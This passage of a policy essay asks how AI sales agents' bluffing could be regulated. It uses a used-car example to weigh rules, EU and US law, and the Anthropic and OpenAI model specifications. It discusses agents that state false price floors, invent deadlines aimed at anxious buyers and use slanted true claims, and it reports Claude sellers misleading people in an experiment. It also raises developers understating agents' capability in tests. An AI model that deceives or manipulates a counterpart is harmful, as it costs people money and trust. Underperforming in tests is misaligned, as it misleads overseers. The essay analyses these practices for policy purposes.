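If two equally good AI agents do all the bargaining, the argument as worded doesn't apply, because it covers only agents that negotiate with people. The buyer's agent can lie about the most she will pay as skillfully as the seller's agent can lie about the least the seller will accept. Over many sales, the gains from lying should roughly cancel out, though some good deals may fail. In one older study, however, the seller's choice of model mattered more than the buyer's. Both principals may also come to depend on whoever built their agents. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that when both sides have the best AI, its suppliers gain influence by deciding what their models will and won't argue for. A supplier whose agents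 bluffed more readily for sellers than for buyers could shift money from buyers to sellers without either side noticing.

As worded, the argument also doesn't cover a strong agent negotiating with a weak one, yet the person using the weak agent still gets a worse deal. That person may not notice, as in Project Deal, where employees with the weaker model got worse prices but were just as satisfied. Equal access to strong agents won't necessarily come about by itself. Tarsney gives the example of a political party that gains an election advantage by getting a cutting-edge system a few months before its rival. Similarly, a car dealer who upgrades in March could have an advantage over buyers until they upgrade in June.

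If the stronger agent wins by bluffing, how much the buyer can complain depends on what she knew when she chose her own agent. A buyer who used a free agent to save $20, knowing that the dealer's was better, accepted the risk, but one who believed that all such agents were about equally good did not. The dealer's agent may be unable to tell which kind of buyer it is dealing with.

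## Which restriction the argument would support

The argument from superior skill seems to support a restriction that covers too much honest persuasion and misses some bluffing. If a lawmaker accepted the argument, the resulting rule might bar AI negotiators from using powers of persuasion that their counterparts can't match. That would cover far more than bluffing. A car dealer's agent might talk a buyer up from $22,000 to $23,000 by explaining, accurately and patiently, why the car's service history makes it worth more than similar ones, and it would be using the same superior skill as an agent that lied. The rule would also allow some bluffing, because an agent whose lies fooled nobody wouldn't break it.

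People who care only about skill can accept that the argument would let a clumsy agent bluff, just as a clumsy salesman may. But a restriction based on skill would be awkward in practice. A dealer's agent could lose permission to bluff overnight when its developer switched to a better model, and the dealer might not notice. Developers would also have a reason to make their agents look less capable in tests than they are.

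The charge of proving too much is more serious, since hardly anyone wants to forbid an AI agent to give a buyer good reasons.

### Deception and skill together

Supporters can reply that deception and skill are wrong only in combination, just as drinking and driving are each legal but driving drunk is not. The analogy doesn't explain why combining deception with skill is wrong, but the quiz experiment suggests a reason. Claude's skill helped quiz takers when it argued for the right answer and harmed them when it argued for the wrong one, so it makes sense to restrict a skilled speaker's deception but not their honest persuasion.

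A true but slanted sales pitch is harder to classify. Suppose fifty similar cars are for sale nearby, at prices spread evenly from $19,000 to $24,000, with an average of $21,500. The agent is asking $22,500. It shows the buyer the twenty most expensive listings, which average about $23,000, and truthfully says that its car costs less than most of them. If she takes the twenty as typical, she overestimates the going price by about $1,500.

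This is deception but not a bluff, because it concerns the market rather than the seller's own position. Human salesmen do it too, and few people expect them to mention a cheaper car down the road. But a salesman may remember three expensive listings, while a program can find and sort all fifty in a second.

The agent's thoroughness could also help the buyer. If she knows it has searched the whole market, she can infer that any listings it left out were cheaper. She couldn't infer this about listings a salesman left out, because he might not have seen them. But a tired first-time buyer probably won't think of this.

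People who give this reply have to decide how far it goes. Restricting every kind of skilled deception would also restrict slanted selling, including much ordinary advertising. If they restrict only false statements, the agent can switch to slanted truths, which may do more damage. A lie about the seller's floor can't push a buyer past her own maximum, but showing her twenty expensive listings can raise that maximum. Superior skill therefore seems a better reason to restrict what an agent says about the market than what it says about its own floor.

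### Five rules in the used-car sale

Someone who still wants a rule about bluffing has at least five to choose from. The table shows how each would treat four tactics the dealer's agent might use on a tired first-time buyer bargaining alone.

| Rule | False floor of $21,000 | True but misleading remark about two callers | False deadline, chosen because she sounds anxious | Twenty genuine but expensive listings |
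|---|---|---|---|---|
| No false statements to people | Forbids | Allows | Forbids | Allows |
| Bluffs allowed, but no targeting of biases | Allows | Allows | Forbids | Allows |
| Bluffs only against a matched counterpart | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Allows |
| Limits on message speed and length | Allows | Allows | Allows | Slows down |
| Notice that the agent is an AI and may bluff | Allows after notice | Allows after notice | Allows after notice | Allows |

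### No false statements to people

The complaint that buyers are bad at discounting claims gives some support to a ban on false statements, since a buyer doesn't need to discount a claim she can rely on. But the ban would also cover agents that bluff no better than a beginner, and bluffs made to professional traders who would ignore them. Superior skill doesn't explain why the ban should cover these cases. The reasons Evans and colleagues give, such as the number of people one system can lie to, explain it better.

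Compliance is fairly easy to check if the dealer keeps records. If the agent's instructions let it accept $20,000 and the transcript contains "I can't go below $21,000," the two contradict each other. A dealer could get round this by telling the agent to accept nothing under $21,000 and to pass lower offers to a manager, who then accepts $20,000. That would make the agent's statement true. Human salesmen use a version of this trick when they go off to ask the manager.

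The dealer would lose whatever the bluff earns. That was $500 in the first example, and it may be less if the dealer's negotiations resemble those over rice and soap. Under the ban, the agent could still ask for $23,000 and decline to discuss its limit. It wouldn't have to open at its floor, which is why Kim and colleagues' bot that never bluffs lost its deal.

Some sellers would gain from the ban. If buyers know that the agent can't lie, they will believe it when it says that its floor is $23,000. But this makes it harder for other sellers to keep their floors secret. Suppose floors range from $20,000 to $23,000. Agents with floors near $23,000 will say so, and buyers will infer that a silent agent has a lower one. An agent with a floor of $22,000 then does better by stating it than by letting buyers assume a lower one. The same reasoning applies to each lower floor in turn, until only agents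 with the lowest floors stay silent and buyers can infer those floors too. Real buyers are rarely this methodical, and a dealer could have its agents refuse all such questions as a matter of policy. Still, under the ban some principals could lose the secrecy of their limits as well as the ability to bluff, and their buyers would pay less as a result.

### Bluffs without targeted pressure

The complaint about unfair advantage would support a rule that lets the agent misstate the lowest price it will accept but bars it from choosing tactics to suit a buyer's weaknesses. The agent could tell every buyer, "I can't go below $21,000," but it couldn't invent a six o'clock deadline for a buyer whose messages suggest that she panics under pressure. It could also open at $27,000 if every buyer saw that price, because the price would exploit a bias without targeting a particular buyer.

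A single conversation will seldom prove a breach, since an agent that mentions a deadline doesn't say why. A regulator could instead test the agent by sending it 1,000 enquiries from calm simulated buyers and 1,000 from anxious ones who are otherwise identical. If false deadlines turned up in 5 per cent of the calm conversations and 40 per cent of the anxious ones, the agent would be targeting anxiety, whatever its developers intended. Cases are harder to judge when a buyer's weakness also makes some information relevant. A buyer who needs a car by Monday should hear which cars the dealer can deliver by Monday, even if this adds to the pressure on her.

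The rule would probably cost the dealer little, since Google's Gemini model usually gained nothing by manipulating people more. For the same reason, the rule may not save buyers much money, and they would still pay for ordinary bluffs. But it would protect the people with the strongest complaint.

### Bluffing only against a match

Premise 2, which makes the permission depend on rough equality of skill, most directly supports a rule that an agent may bluff only against a counterpart of similar ability. This rule is hard to apply because somebody has to judge the counterpart's ability, usually from a few chat messages, and both sides have reasons to distort the result. A professional trader could write, "First car, terrified of making a mistake," to get honest treatment. A dealer could class any buyer who mentions a price guide as an expert to permit bluffing.

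A workable version would use categories that an inspector can check. For example, it might allow an AI to bluff registered businesses and other AI agents, but not consumers bargaining for themselves. Professional traders are protected by their knowledge of the market, so these categories would also suit them better than a strict test of skill would.

Even this version could penalise buyers for getting help. Suppose an AI agent would save a buyer $300 by finding better comparisons, but using it would allow the dealer's agent to bluff, which would cost her $500. She would be $200 better off without an agent. The dealer would lose its profits from bluffing consumers but keep its profits from bluffing everyone else.

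### Slower and shorter messages

Limits on speed and length would be the simplest to enforce, because counting words and seconds is easier than judging honesty or skill. They also have some experimental support, since holding an AI to a human pace removed its lead over coached debaters. But they would do little to prevent bluffing, because a bluff can be as short as "I can't go below $21,000."

The limits would mostly restrict information. A dealer's agent that answered twelve questions as fully as the unrestricted AI in that experiment would write about 3,500 words, which would take more than an hour and a half at the restricted pace. The buyer would have to wait or do without facts about the warranty and the brakes, and the dealer would lose customers who wouldn't wait.

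The overreach objection applies fully to these limits because they slow honest and dishonest agents equally. The limits make the most sense if the harm comes from overwhelming the buyer with selected facts. Even then, an agent restricted to three listings could choose the three most expensive.

### A warning with a number in it

Disclosure is meant to address the complaint that buyers can't properly discount what an AI tells them. A notice saying "You are chatting with an AI" won't do much, given how little the warning and labels changed people's choices in the shopping experiment. It also doesn't tell the buyer that the agent works for the dealer and may misstate the lowest price it will accept, which is what the buyer most needs to know. Even a buyer who knows this doesn't know how much to subtract from the price the agent claims is its lowest.

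The dealer could state in the notice how much the agent exaggerates, for instance that its stated floor was on average $1,400 above its real one over the last thousand sales. If the agent exaggerated by very different amounts to different buyers, the dealer might need to give the range too.

An inspector can easily see whether the notice is there, but to check the figure, the inspector would need to compare the agent's stated floors with the dealer's instructions. The inspector would then face the same trick with the manager as under a ban on false statements. Comparing the stated floors with final sale prices instead would understate the exaggeration, because when a buyer believes a false floor and pays it, the agent appears to have told the truth. The understatement would be greatest where the bluffs worked best.

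Publishing the figure would cost the dealer most of what its agent gains by bluffing. People may also offer less when a notice reminds them that they are dealing with a machine. A notice also risks shifting responsibility to buyers. If a bargainer can assume a risk, as Strudler holds, a buyer who has read "this agent may bluff" has less to complain about afterwards, even if she was too tired to act on the warning.

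Someone convinced only by the argument from skill should probably prefer a published figure combined with a ban on targeting. These measures address the complaints about discounting and unfair advantage while still allowing an agent to persuade people honestly. A ban on false statements is simpler and would cover more, but most of the case for it doesn't depend on skill.

### The European ban on manipulative AI

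Existing rules come at the problem from other directions. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned certain uses of AI since February 2025. One of its bans applies when four conditions hold together:

- The system uses techniques that people aren't conscious of, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
- The aim or the effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision".
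- The person therefore makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- This causes "significant harm" to that person or others, or is reasonably likely to.

If the dealer told its agent to misstate its floor, the $21,000 bluff may well be a purposefully deceptive technique. It less clearly impairs the buyer's ability to make an informed decision. She can still inspect the car and compare prices, and she lacks only a figure that the dealer was entitled to keep secret. Paying $22,500 instead of $22,000 is arguably a decision she wouldn't otherwise have made, but losing $500 on a car that she would have bought for $24,000 is hardly significant harm. An agent that talked someone into a car loan they could never repay would be a much better candidate for the Act's ban. Under the Act's preamble, common and legitimate commercial practices also aren't harmful manipulation in themselves if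 they comply with other laws.

Article 5 separately bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability in a way that causes significant harm. The vulnerability has to come from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, which could include extreme poverty. Being bad at haggling would not qualify on its own.

The preamble justifies these bans by the damage manipulation does to people's autonomy and free choice. The bans apply to AI systems and not to human salesmen, but they don't require the AI to be better at manipulation than a human. Article 50 of the Act comes closer to the disclosure rule. It requires that people be able to tell they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, but it doesn't require a warning about bluffing.

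An older European law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, is stricter about false deadlines. It forbids traders to rush consumers into a decision by falsely claiming that an offer will last only a very short time. This rule applies to both human and AI sellers, regardless of their skill.

### Deceptive practices in American law

In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under the commission's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something likely to affect their choices. The commission doesn't have to prove that the seller meant to deceive anyone.

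The lowest price a salesman will accept for a car affects what buyers choose, so whether a false claim about that price is deceptive depends largely on whether a reasonable buyer would believe it. A human salesman's false claim is probably not deceptive, for much the same reason that it isn't fraud.

Skill could matter here, although the test doesn't mention it. If experiments showed that reasonable buyers believed an AI's stated floor but not a salesman's, the same statement could be deceptive from the AI and lawful from the salesman. The 2024 study in which people imagined haggling with an algorithm is weak evidence of such a difference. If a seller aims a practice at a particular group, the commission considers how a reasonable member of that group would take it. An agent that used its boldest bluffs only on nervous beginners would therefore be at greater legal risk than one that told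 everybody the same thing.

Under the separate ban on unfair practices, a practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The commission can treat a small harm to many people as substantial, so bluffing that takes $500 from each of 10,000 buyers might qualify because of its scale. The agent's skill would matter more to whether buyers could reasonably have avoided the loss, but a dealer would reply that they could have checked a price guide or gone elsewhere.

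### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values and conduct the company wants from Claude, goes further than either body of law. It directs Claude to be honest and considerate toward the other party in a negotiation, without representing that party's interests. It also rules out creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing. A Claude agent selling the car should therefore not state the false floor, mention the two callers or present the twenty most expensive listings as typical, but it can keep the seller's limit private.

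A buyer who uses the dealer's own chat window has further protection, because Claude then treats her as a user and not just as an outside party. Anthropic doesn't allow businesses to have Claude manipulate users against their own interests, and it gives false urgency as an example.

Under its constitution, Claude should not mislead people with technically true statements, but the Claude sellers usually did so in the negotiations over rice and soap.

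Anthropic's reason for this strictness resembles the argument from skill. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, by the commentator Mowshowitz, quotes the company's explanation that people need to be able to trust AIs as these become "more capable than us and more influential in society". "Capable" here refers to general ability, and the concern is whether people can trust what AI tells them about itself and the world. That concern would remain even if Claude were a poor negotiator whose bluffs anyone could discount.

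OpenAI gives a dealer more freedom in its Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) wrote that its models should by default avoid misleading anyone, including people outside the conversation, whether through false statements or by withholding important facts. But a user, or a developer building a product on the model, could override the default with an explicit instruction. The dealer would have to tell the agent to misstate its floor, not just to get the best price, and that instruction would be useful evidence for anyone checking the agent's honesty. OpenAI added that using its models to mislead others might violate its usage policies.

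That version contains two passages that a dealer might cite in defence of bluffing. In one example, a user asks for made-up government statistics for a satirical article, and OpenAI comments that this isn't lying because the user has no "reasonable expectation of truth". Kim and colleagues defend price bluffs for nearly the same reason.

The other passage covers information that a developer has explicitly marked as confidential. The model should preferably refuse to answer. Misleading by omission is the next best option, followed by an outright lie, and revealing the secret is the worst. Suppose a buyer asks, "Would you take $20,000, yes or no?" If the agent has refused every such question, another refusal reveals nothing, so it doesn't need to lie. But if it has already said no to $18,000 and $19,000, a sudden refusal at $20,000 reveals its floor, and a false "no" would be the preferred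 answer. OpenAI wrote the passage with people trying to extract hidden instructions in mind, so applying it to car sales may go further than the company intended.

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI published a revised Model Spec, which its post *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes as reorganised around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, while care includes following relevant social and professional norms. Those two values could conflict in a trade where everyone bluffs about price.

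The revision probably hasn't changed much for the dealer. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found it similar to the old version in philosophy and practice. Users can still explicitly override what OpenAI calls user-level principles, which in 2025 included the rule against lying.

In the 2025 version, OpenAI cited its models' advancing "persuasion capabilities" as its reason for barring them from producing material designed to manipulate the political views of particular people or groups. Neither users nor developers could override this restriction. A model could write a general speech for a candidate, but not a letter that played on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor.

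This is much like the ban on targeted pressure, but applied to votes instead of prices, even though tailoring messages seems to add little to AI's ability to change political views.
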